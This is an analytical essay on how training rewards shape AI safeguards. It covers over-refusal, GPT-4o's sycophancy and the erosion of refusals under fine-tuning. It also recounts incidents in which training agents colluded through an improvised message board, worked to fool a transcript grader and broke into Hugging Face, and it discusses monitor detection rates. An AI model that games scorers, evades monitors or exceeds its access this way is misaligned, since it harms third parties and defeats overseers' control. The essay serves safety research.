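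A copying experiment gives better evidence of conflict. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons into the mixed models, first from the helpfulness-only models and then from the harmlessness-only ones, and checked whether accuracy moved the same way both times. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), the shared neurons scored −0.5 on the harmlessness tests, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On the helpfulness tests, both scores were close to zero. So the two aims seem to need different activity from the same neurons, but mainly when the scorer judges safety.

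These results are about small scorers, not chat models. Anthropic had found that larger scorers handle the two aims together better, so a modern reward model may well rank refusals of dangerous requests more reliably than these did.

### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Another approach is to score safety and helpfulness on separate prompts. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about each request before answering. On harmful prompts, a safety classifier set the reward, so a detailed answer gained nothing by being helpful. On harmless prompts, the reward came from a general reward model that gave higher scores for completing the task.

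The harmless prompts were essential. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum, responses became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. The classifier gave the maximum score to any harmless response, even a blank one, so refusing everything was the easiest way to get a high score.

Kim and colleagues then trained versions of the model on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. As the harmful share rose, the model resisted attacks better but also refused more of the harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Changing the share had little effect under supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, which suggests that the reward drove the shift. The trade-off improved when the harmless prompts included some that sounded dangerous and the model was rewarded for answering them.

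When the researchers used the general reward model on the harmful prompts too, instead of a separate reward, the results fell on nearly the same curve but over a narrower range. That model does well on a standard benchmark that includes safety, so it presumably already scored refusals higher on most of the harmful prompts. A single reward model doesn't necessarily discourage refusals if it has learned when to score them higher.

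A developer could also add a helpfulness score to a safety score on every prompt. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a response is a number between 0 and 1. One reward is highest at 0 and the other at 1. Their equally weighted sum is highest at 0.5, where each reward reaches only three quarters of its maximum. For a dangerous request, such a compromise might be an answer that leaves out a few steps but is still harmful.

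### Requests that could be either

Separate rewards remove the opposition on prompts that the developer has labelled correctly and the model can tell apart. On the remaining prompts it persists. Suppose the training set contains a group of requests that all look alike to the model, and the developer has labelled a fraction q of them harmful. On the harmful ones a refusal earns 1 and an answer earns 0.3. On the harmless ones an answer earns 0.8 and a refusal 0.2. The model has to treat them all the same way, so the average gain from answering is

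0.6 × (1 − q) − 0.7 × q

This is positive when q is below about 46%, so training pushes the model to answer every request in the group, including the harmful ones. Above that level, the model is pushed to refuse them all, even the harmless ones. Adding harmful prompts to the training set raises q, which would explain why Kim and colleagues' models moved from compliance towards refusal as the mix changed.

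The group shrinks if the model gets better at telling requests apart, and reasoning seems to help with that. Kim and colleagues got a better trade-off with reasoning, and their model reasoned for longer where the right response was less obvious. Its reasoning averaged 290 tokens (word fragments) for requests to write hate speech and 457 for requests for advice it wasn't qualified to give. But some requests stay ambiguous however long the model reasons. A nurse and a poisoner might ask about a lethal dose in the same words. Somebody then has to decide how much harm to accept in return for being helpful, unless the model can find a response that is useful only to the nurse.

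In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) tried to make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in its reasoning. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models rarely considered the harmful reading. When the models did, their final answers tended to be harmful too. So the researchers rewarded their model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and, separately, for ending with a safe answer. They expected this practice to help the model recognise harmless requests more easily.

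Their combined score for resisting attacks and complying with ambiguous but harmless requests was 0.930. The same model scored 0.892 when trained with a reward for the answer alone, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the earlier method scored 0.909. The gains are modest, and the scoring is lenient because it uses a quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares). A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still get 0.71.

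In an earlier version of the method, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became more and more harmful, first on harmful prompts and then on harmless ones, and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. The researchers attribute this to the answers soon becoming as safe as they could get, while the reward for harmful reasoning kept changing the model, whose KL limit covered both kinds of prompt. Even if a developer keeps the two rewards separate, both still change the same weights.

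The final version solved this by rewarding each part of the response separately. It may still cause problems for anyone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of harm, because training has rewarded those signs.

### User approval and GPT-4o

A reward for pleasing people can weaken learned restraints other than refusal. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

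OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

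A new reward can do this without any change to the old one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises the approval reward by 0.3. If approval has 10% of the weight in the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.15. If approval has half the weight, flattery raises the total by 0.05. Restraint earns the higher total until approval's weight passes 40%, after which flattery does.

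OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. Its offline tests mostly looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users in a small trial had liked it. That trial was a poor check because OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. A more sycophantic model could therefore be expected to do better.

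It is uncertain how much of the damage came from the approval reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI does not mention retraining the model without the approval reward, which would have been the obvious way to isolate its effect.

### When the push is real

The extreme case is a model trained only for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues report that such models were "far easier to red-team" than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on a scorer that rates harmful responses higher could explain this, but so could the lack of harmlessness training, because the helpfulness-only models may never have learned the refusals that the other models had. Separating the two explanations would require taking a model that already refuses, training it on a pure helpfulness score, and counting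 its refusals before and after.

Training pushes against refusals only on prompts where the scorer rates compliance higher. Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed scorers rated the refusal higher in 87% of the offensive cases but only 42% of the dangerous ones. A policy trained on those scores might well keep refusing to write insults but stop refusing requests about poisons, and a developer who looked only at the average over all harmful prompts could miss the change.

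If the training prompts include no dangerous requests, even a pure helpfulness score never rewards the model for complying with one. If the model refuses fewer dangerous requests after this training, the change is a side effect of what it learned from the other prompts.

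## Does rewarding task completion push agents past their restrictions?

Training on a helpfulness score discourages refusals because people prefer answers, but developers usually train agents on a verifiable reward, such as 1 for a program that runs and 0 for one that doesn't. The check doesn't measure whether the agent respected restrictions such as a missing permission or a blocked internet connection, but depending on the task, the reward can still affect whether agents learn to respect them.

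### When a restriction costs reward

Suppose an agent is blocked from the internet and rewarded for completing its task. If the task is to sort a spreadsheet, the agent can do all the work offline, so getting around the block would not raise its score. If the task is to fill in the spreadsheet from documents stored online, only attempts that get around the block can earn the reward.

The second task comes from a real training run. OpenAI describes it in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on linked documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent searched for a solution for a long time, then tried and failed to reach the internet through one of the few services available to it.

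With a reward of 1 or 0, the reward gap on each task is the success rate of circumventing the restriction minus the success rate of permitted methods. Suppose a circumvention leads to success 90% of the time. On a task that the agent solves 95% of the time by permitted means, the gap is −0.05, so training slightly discourages the circumvention. On a task that is impossible by permitted means, the gap is +0.9. If one task in twenty is impossible and the rest are like the first, the average gap is close to zero (−0.0025), but the agent can learn to respect the restriction on ordinary tasks and circumvent it on impossible ones. It can tell them apart easily because the permitted methods have already failed on the impossible ones.

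Some training methods enlarge the effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task, then adjusts each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If only one of 64 attempts at a nearly impossible task succeeds, its adjusted reward is √63, or about 7.9, compared with 1 for each success on a task where half the attempts succeed. If all 64 attempts fail, the update changes nothing, so a task that is impossible within the restriction doesn't train the agent to violate it until some attempt does so and scores.

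### One success in a million attempts

How soon that happens depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds in this way with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np)

If p is one in a million, five million attempts would produce five successes on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Testers who had tried the restriction a few thousand times would almost certainly have seen none.

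Five successes among five million attempts may change little by themselves, since each update to a behaviour scales with p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's probability, and this is tiny. But training can also make the circumvention more likely without rewarding it as a whole. Suppose it takes three steps, and the agent takes each one independently in one attempt out of a hundred. All three then occur together in one attempt out of a million. If rewards on other tasks raise the probability of each step to one in ten, the full sequence occurs in one attempt out of a thousand.

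The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If agents can share what they find, one agent's success can help all of them.

### What OpenAI's training runs rewarded

OpenAI's agents began to share information during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note on a shared service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own requests, until the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet, partly with the help of what they had read on the message board.

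These episodes show what the agents tried, but to know which way the reward pushed them, we also need to know which attempts scored. OpenAI gives two examples of attempts that earned a positive reward. In the first, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but it found a way to get the original and copied it. In the second, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, took control of parts of the system it was not supposed to control, and changed the time from there.

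OpenAI also reviewed the written reasoning from past runs and found that cheating rose during the training runs that contributed to the July incident. Out-of-scope probing of infrastructure rose during one of them. In one run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that the other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

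An opposing reward would produce trends like these, but so might training an agent to be persistent, because a persistent agent tries more things before it stops. OpenAI was training the internal model behind most of the July activity to be persistent, so probing could have become more common even if it never raised the score. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could compare the rewards of attempts at the same task with and without probing, or repeat part of the training with the broken tasks removed. The individual cases show that training sometimes rewarded circumvention, but not how much of the rise those rewards caused.

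Cheating is also hard to distinguish from skill. Agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history, and OpenAI notes that developers often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI ran its agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

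The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

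The breach happened during a test, which doesn't update a model's weights, so it shows what the models were disposed to do by July. The breach must have come from earlier training or from how OpenAI set up the test.

The set-up clearly contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved in many attempts, and some of these were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is good evidence that agents look for ways around a restriction mainly when they cannot complete the task by permitted means. However, agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that participation in the board could rise with the amount of reasoning, so some of the difference may come from time alone.

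#### What the score paid for

The agents were instructed to use one specified flaw in each target and warned that other approaches would fail. To prove success, they had to submit a secret string from the target. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce these strings without attacking the targets. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer checked only the string, so the agents could have passed by submitting one produced this way.

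They held back because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this grader, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The tools classified 97 as interested in the scorer. They identified this as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

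OpenAI describes the same events as an attempt to find the solutions online. Which account is right affects what a developer should fix. If the agents were looking for answers, a scorer that rejected copied answers would remove the incentive. According to METR, the agents already expected such a scorer, so they looked for a way to defeat it. An agent may try to get past a rule enforced through the grade as it would any other external safeguard.

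#### Whether training had rewarded it

OpenAI says that training had rewarded probing and copying. It also reports that the internal model's training overlapped with the period in which agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and it found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. So the situation the model faced in July was much like earlier ones in which training had rewarded such behavior.

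Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Shortly before making that agreement, METR had called for independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour in incidents of this kind, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The published reports on the July incident contain no such independent investigation.

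No obvious reward explains some of what the agents did. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, to give the others information about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused unless it had already given up on the task, as some of these agents had. OpenAI believes the agents began cooperating through unofficial channels because they generalised from training with an official collaboration tool, where working together is useful. If that's right, a habit that was legitimately rewarded in training helped agents get past restrictions in a setting where no reward encouraged it.

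The agents' reasoning shows that many of them knew where the limits were. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. METR found that such doubts very rarely limited what agents did, although one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Training could have eroded restraint the models had learned earlier, or the models could have never learned restraint for situations like this one. The July transcripts are consistent with both explanations.

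Models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure depended heavily on context. In later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the system prompt and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. These additions can evidently prevent much of the behaviour without changing the model's weights. But training runs often lack them, so the behaviour can appear more freely during training, where reward can strengthen it.

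### Incidents elsewhere

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a milder case in its own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on outside services while trying to get into a simulated network and retrieve a secret string. AISI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, which may have contributed. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a disposition to break restrictions than the July breach, where the agents had a clear rule and discussed it at length. It also provides no new information about the model's training.

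Agents have also taken unwanted actions in ordinary work, where there is no test score to earn. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

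OpenAI's explanation is that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. As with rare successes in training, small chances add up. If an agent has a 1% chance of an unwanted action in each hour of work, it has a 38% chance over 48 hours. A developer can therefore see more incidents after lengthening the tasks even if the model's disposition has not changed. This is another reason not to infer which way a reward pushes a model from a count of incidents.

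### Taking the reward away from circumvention

The most direct remedy is to repair or remove tasks that an agent can't complete within its restrictions. OpenAI tries to do this, but says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee for every task in a large run. For example, a service failure can make a previously solvable task impossible.

OpenAI also plans to use reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning. How much this helps depends on how often the reward models detect circumvention and how much they reduce the reward when they do. Suppose again that circumvention succeeds 90% of the time, and that a detected attempt gets no reward. If permitted methods succeed 20% of the time, the reward models must detect more than 78% of circumventions before respecting the restriction yields more reward on average. If the task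 is impossible by permitted methods, respecting the restriction yields no reward, so circumvention yields more on average unless the reward models detect every attempt.

For training to discourage circumvention on impossible tasks, the developer has to penalize attempts that are caught. If a caught attempt scores −1 instead of 0, the monitor needs to catch only about 47% of circumventions. Both calculations assume a fixed detection rate, but training can lower it by favouring circumventions that the monitor misses.

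The developer could also reward an agent for reporting that it can't finish a task within the rules. OpenAI's plans include training models to be more honest about their failures, which might serve this purpose. Suppose the monitor catches half of all circumventions and caught attempts score 0. Circumvention then scores 0.45 on average, so an honest report has to score more than that. But if the developer can't tell impossible tasks from hard ones, it has to give the same reward for giving up on either, and the agent will maximize its reward by giving up on every task it expects to solve less than 45% of the time. This is the agent's version of over-refusal, and it is a serious drawback for a developer that wants persistence. The July models had rarely given up on anything.

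### Evidence before a training run

As part of its response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the pauses to both the breach and early evidence suggesting that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

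Asking for evidence before a training run brings training closer to the use of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training, as well as deployment. A safety case for public release alone would not have covered the model behind most of the July breach, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

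For a training run, the developer would have to argue that the reward won't teach the model to get past its restrictions, and small runs give limited support for that. If a circumvention never appears in n independent attempts, its probability per attempt is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 100,000 attempts without a circumvention, the probability could still be about three in 100,000, which would mean 150 expected circumventions in a run of five million attempts. To show in this way that the expected number in the larger run is less than one, the developer would need 15 million attempts without a circumvention, three times as many as in the run itself.

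So a developer can't make the case by counting alone. It could instead give agents impossible tasks and long time limits, the conditions where circumvention is most likely, and check how the scorer treats what they do. Based on OpenAI's figures, this test would probably find problems much sooner than a random sample of tasks. It would still miss openings that exist only in the full-scale system, such as a shared service that lets thousands of agents find each other's notes.

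The developer would also have to decide in advance which findings should stop the run. OpenAI now plans severity thresholds for intervening in reinforcement learning and acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An internal team had noticed the message board and disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using the board during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

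## What happens to a safeguard that the reward ignores?

Training on a reward unrelated to refusals, such as one for correct answers to school mathematics, doesn't penalize refusals, but it still changes the weights they depend on.

A simple geometric argument suggests that the refusals should survive. Suppose a model has n weights and its refusals depend on only d directions in the space of those weights. If an update points in a random direction, no direction is special, so each one gets 1/n of the update's squared length on average. The d sensitive directions together get

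expected share of squared length = d/n

In a model with 8 billion weights and 8,000 sensitive directions, that share is one millionth. The update moves the model along the sensitive directions by about a thousandth of the update's full length. Long training adds little movement, because the squared lengths of independent random steps add up, rather than the lengths themselves. Ten thousand such steps would together move the model along these directions by about a tenth of the length of one step.

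*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result and uses it as a baseline, but argues that real training does much more damage than the baseline predicts.

Much depends on d, the number of sensitive directions, which is unknown. Springer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changing a carefully chosen 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while changing a random 3% did almost nothing. If 3% of all directions were sensitive, a random update would move the model along them by about 17% of the update's length, which is not negligible. Training updates also follow the gradient of a task rather than a random direction, and the task may use some of the same directions as refusals.

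### Harmful answers after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues ran the most encouraging experiments. They tested six models trained by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward for mathematics or code, and two that had learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. Each model responded to 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets, and a classifier judged the responses. Compared with the models they started from, the six reinforcement learning models had a rate of harmful responses 3.2 percentage points lower on average, while the rate for the two supervised models was 24.8 points higher.

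The averages hide large differences between models. On the biggest test set, with 1,000 prompts, the rates of harmful responses were:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable reward, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable reward, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifiable reward, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
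| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable reward, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with almost no safeguard. Excluding its two runs changes the average over all five test sets from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of about 2.4.

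Even that model's improvement may not be a gain in safety. A second scorer, which rated harmfulness from 0 to 4, gave the model 2.90 before training and 2.86 and 2.76 after the two runs. The classifier doesn't count vague or very short responses as harmful, so the model may have become worse at giving usable answers without becoming more inclined to refuse.

The 32-billion-parameter model matters more because it started with a working safeguard. Its harmfulness rate rose 5.8 points on the largest test set, about four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although its rates on the four smaller sets barely changed. Cho and colleagues' significance test could not reveal a rise in a single model because it pooled all six and tested for an overall rise in harmfulness.

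The last three rows of the table give the fairest comparison between the two kinds of training, because all three models started from the same model. Training with a verifiable reward still does much better, but the models didn't learn the same amount. On a test of competition mathematics, the starting model scored 13.3%, the model trained with a verifiable reward scored 16.7%, and the supervised models scored 60.0% and 53.3%. We wouldn't expect a model that hardly changed at mathematics to change much at anything else. A better experiment would train both kinds of model to the same score and then compare their refusals.

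Neither kind of training rewarded the models for answering dangerous requests, yet one caused several times as much harm as the other. So what happens to a safeguard depends on more than whether the reward ignores it.

The difference may arise because supervised fine-tuning also teaches the tone, length and habits of someone else's responses, while reinforcement learning works with the model's own. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes how GRPO can reinforce only what a model already generates consistently, so the model's safe habits limit what it explores. This would keep harmful responses from becoming more common on the training prompts. It doesn't explain why refusals should survive on other prompts, where the danger is spillover from training.

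### Results that are less encouraging

Other researchers have found more damage from reinforcement learning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from, using prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scoring the output automatically. The chat models had an average toxicity score of 17.7%, compared with 31.4% for reasoning models trained with GRPO-style reinforcement learning and 41.9% for those trained with supervised learning. When the instructions explicitly forbade toxic content, the scores were 13.5%, 20.9% and 40.9%, respectively.

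The methods rank in the same order as in the work of Cho and colleagues, but here reinforcement learning did clear harm. It did the most harm of any method on another measure, agreement with stereotypes. These figures are averages over different sets of models, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap between the methods. Avoiding toxic language is also different from refusing dangerous requests, and one could weaken without the other.

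Spillover can cause over-refusal as well as compliance. On short, harmless questions about ethics, the supervised models refused 82.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the chat models. Kini and colleagues also found that models whose responses had moved further from the original, as measured by KL divergence, often had larger problems. That fits the idea that the amount of change matters, whatever kind of training produced it.

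An earlier result shows that a safeguard can weaken while appearing intact. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The models kept most of their refusals of harmful requests, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed most of the decline in safety. In stress tests, however, their searches were less safe than those of the models they came from, and GRPO reduced safety more than PPO, an older method.

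The largest losses come from supervised fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters extra safety training, after which the models complied with none of the harmful requests in the main test. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless instruction-following examples. After 25 updates (five passes over the data in batches of 20), one Llama model complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests.

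Those 25 updates also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.5% to 52.5%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the score was 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues correctly stress that safety suffered far more than knowledge did, but a developer would probably discard a model in this state.

Their gentler runs, which used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), are better evidence. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Training on 100 harmless examples this way raised the same Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 24.5%, while its MMLU score rose by a point. So refusals can erode without any general loss of ability. But the equivalent Qwen model complied with only 0.1% of harmful requests after 100 examples, although 5,000 examples brought it to 21.2%.

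### How curvature can bend training towards a safeguard

Springer and colleagues offer an explanation of how training that starts out harmless can end up damaging refusals. It relies on three conditions.

The first is that safety depends strongly on only a few directions. They measure this with the Fisher information matrix, F, which records how much the model's responses to safety-related prompts change when its weights move slightly. For a small movement Δ,

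damage ≈ ½ × ΔᵀFΔ

where damage means the KL divergence between the original responses and the new ones. If every sensitive direction has a sensitivity of at least λ, moving a distance δ along them causes damage of at least about ½λδ².

The second condition is that the task's gradient is almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions at the start, so the first updates barely move the weights along them. The third is that the gradient turns towards those directions as the weights change. Whether it turns depends on the curvature of the task's loss.

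Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let x be a weight that improves the task and y a weight that the refusals depend on, both starting at 0, and let the task's loss be

loss = −x − cxy

Gradient descent changes x at a rate of 1 + cy and y at a rate of cx. At the start x is 0, so y doesn't move at all. Once x has grown, y begins to move as well, because changing it now helps the task. Early in training x is about t, where t is the training time, and y is about ct²/2. The damage is then

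½λy² ≈ λc²t⁴/8

With c at 0.02 and λ at 100, the damage is 0.005 at t = 1, 0.08 at t = 2 and 1.28 at t = 4. Each doubling of the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The general proof works the same way. If g is the gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the movement after a short time t is

movement ≈ −tg + (t²/2)Hg

Weighted by sensitivity, the first term's component along the sensitive directions is at most about εt for some small ε. The second term bends the path, and the third condition requires its weighted component along those directions to be at least γt²/2 for some positive γ. If ε is zero, the damage early in training is at least about half the square of γt²/2, which is γ²t⁴/8.

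If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, the damage would grow with t². The predicted t⁴ growth is slower when t is small, so the theory predicts little damage at first, followed by a steep rise. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is why refusals sometimes seem to collapse suddenly. It would also explain why methods that only steer the first updates away from the sensitive directions could fail later.

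The damage they call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only if the third condition holds. In the example, y never moves if c is zero. The result also covers only an early period of unknown length, and when ε isn't zero, the lower bound on the movement is negative until t passes 2ε/γ. If the early period ends before then, the theorem doesn't guarantee any movement.

The theory doesn't predict the direction of the change either. It assumes that the original model is ideal, so any change in its responses to safety prompts counts as damage, even a change towards more refusals. The theory therefore can't tell us whether a model will comply with more dangerous requests. It still fits the evidence better than a theory in which indifferent training always weakens refusals, because the supervised models that began refusing harmless ethics questions had drifted too.

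### Which parts of the theory have been tested

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition by estimating F for small Qwen and Llama models from 100 safe responses. A few directions dominated, partly because a matrix built from 100 examples can't have more than 100 sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using 100 safety examples and 100 science questions. In the parts of the model they measured, the strongest direction accounted for an average of 49% of the sensitivity for safety and 27% for science, so safety seems to depend on fewer directions than an ordinary skill.

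For the second test, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on seven datasets, calculated how much the total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions, and compared this overlap with a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. When they trained all the weights, the datasets with the highest harmfulness scores mostly had the largest overlap. The main exception was a set of 100 examples chosen from harmless data because they resembled harmful data. Its harmfulness score was high, but its overlap was not unusually large.

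With LoRA, they found no clear relation. They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their results include two exceptions. LoRA training on dialogue summaries and on mathematics left the Llama model's score at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

The experiments didn't test the curvature term, because calculating it for a large model takes too much compute. The overlap test can't replace that measurement because it uses only the total change in the weights at the end of training. That change would be large along the sensitive directions whether the gradient pointed along them from the start or turned toward them later.

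A test that takes fewer resources might separate the effect of initial overlap from that of curvature. A developer could save the weights at regular intervals and measure how far they have moved along the original sensitive directions. Early on, this distance would grow in proportion to t if the overlap was there from the start, t² if curvature caused the movement, and the square root of t if random noise in the updates caused it.

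Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They used two methods to pick out the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and fine-tuned Llama models on those. The models still complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. The curvature theory would predict roughly this result for training that starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. But the selected examples may still have conflicted somewhat with safety, and 25 large updates could have taken the models well beyond the early period that the theory describes.

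Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with the theory. Safety training lowered the model's sensitivity by a factor of about 100 in most layers, so the aligned model was in a flat region rather than a sharp one. The p(1 − p) factor from the two-outcome example may explain this, since it is close to zero when a model almost always refuses. But a large enough change in the weights can move the model out of the flat region, and the formula for small movements then no longer applies. Low sensitivity at the start is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard is sturdy.

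Guo and colleagues think a damaged model still recognises dangerous requests, but fine-tuning disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal. To support this, they copied the last layer's activity from the aligned model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But the last layer's activity largely determines the next word, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

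The ease of repair is stronger evidence. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous. But they might teach it to refuse harmless requests too, and a test of general knowledge wouldn't reveal that.

Developers may also be able to prepare a safeguard for later training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the original safety training so that its effects last longer. The modified method did as well as ordinary GRPO in the safety tests. During later fine-tuning of a Mistral and a Qwen model on general instructions, the modified method's best setting preserved more of the safety reward than GRPO did as the models moved away from their starting points.

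The tests of the geometry all used supervised fine-tuning. The theory could also apply to reinforcement learning, since that follows a gradient too. But reinforcement learning's updates depend on the model's own changing responses, and none of these studies has checked whether those updates bend in the same way.

### When the safeguard uses something the task needs

Curvature can damage a safeguard even when the damage earns no reward. A reward that ignores the safeguard can also create an incentive to weaken it if the safeguard and the task compete for a limited resource.

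In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a simple model in which a designer wants more of several attributes of the world, but the reward counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resource, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. They prove that, under these conditions, if optimization converges, every attribute the reward omits ends up at its lowest value.

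To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly doesn't reduce the reward and frees some of the resource. Using that resource to raise a rewarded attribute increases the reward, so the starting point can't have maximized it.

Consider an agent with ten minutes for each task. It spends x minutes on the work and y minutes checking that its actions are permitted, so

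x + y ≤ 10, with x and y at least 0

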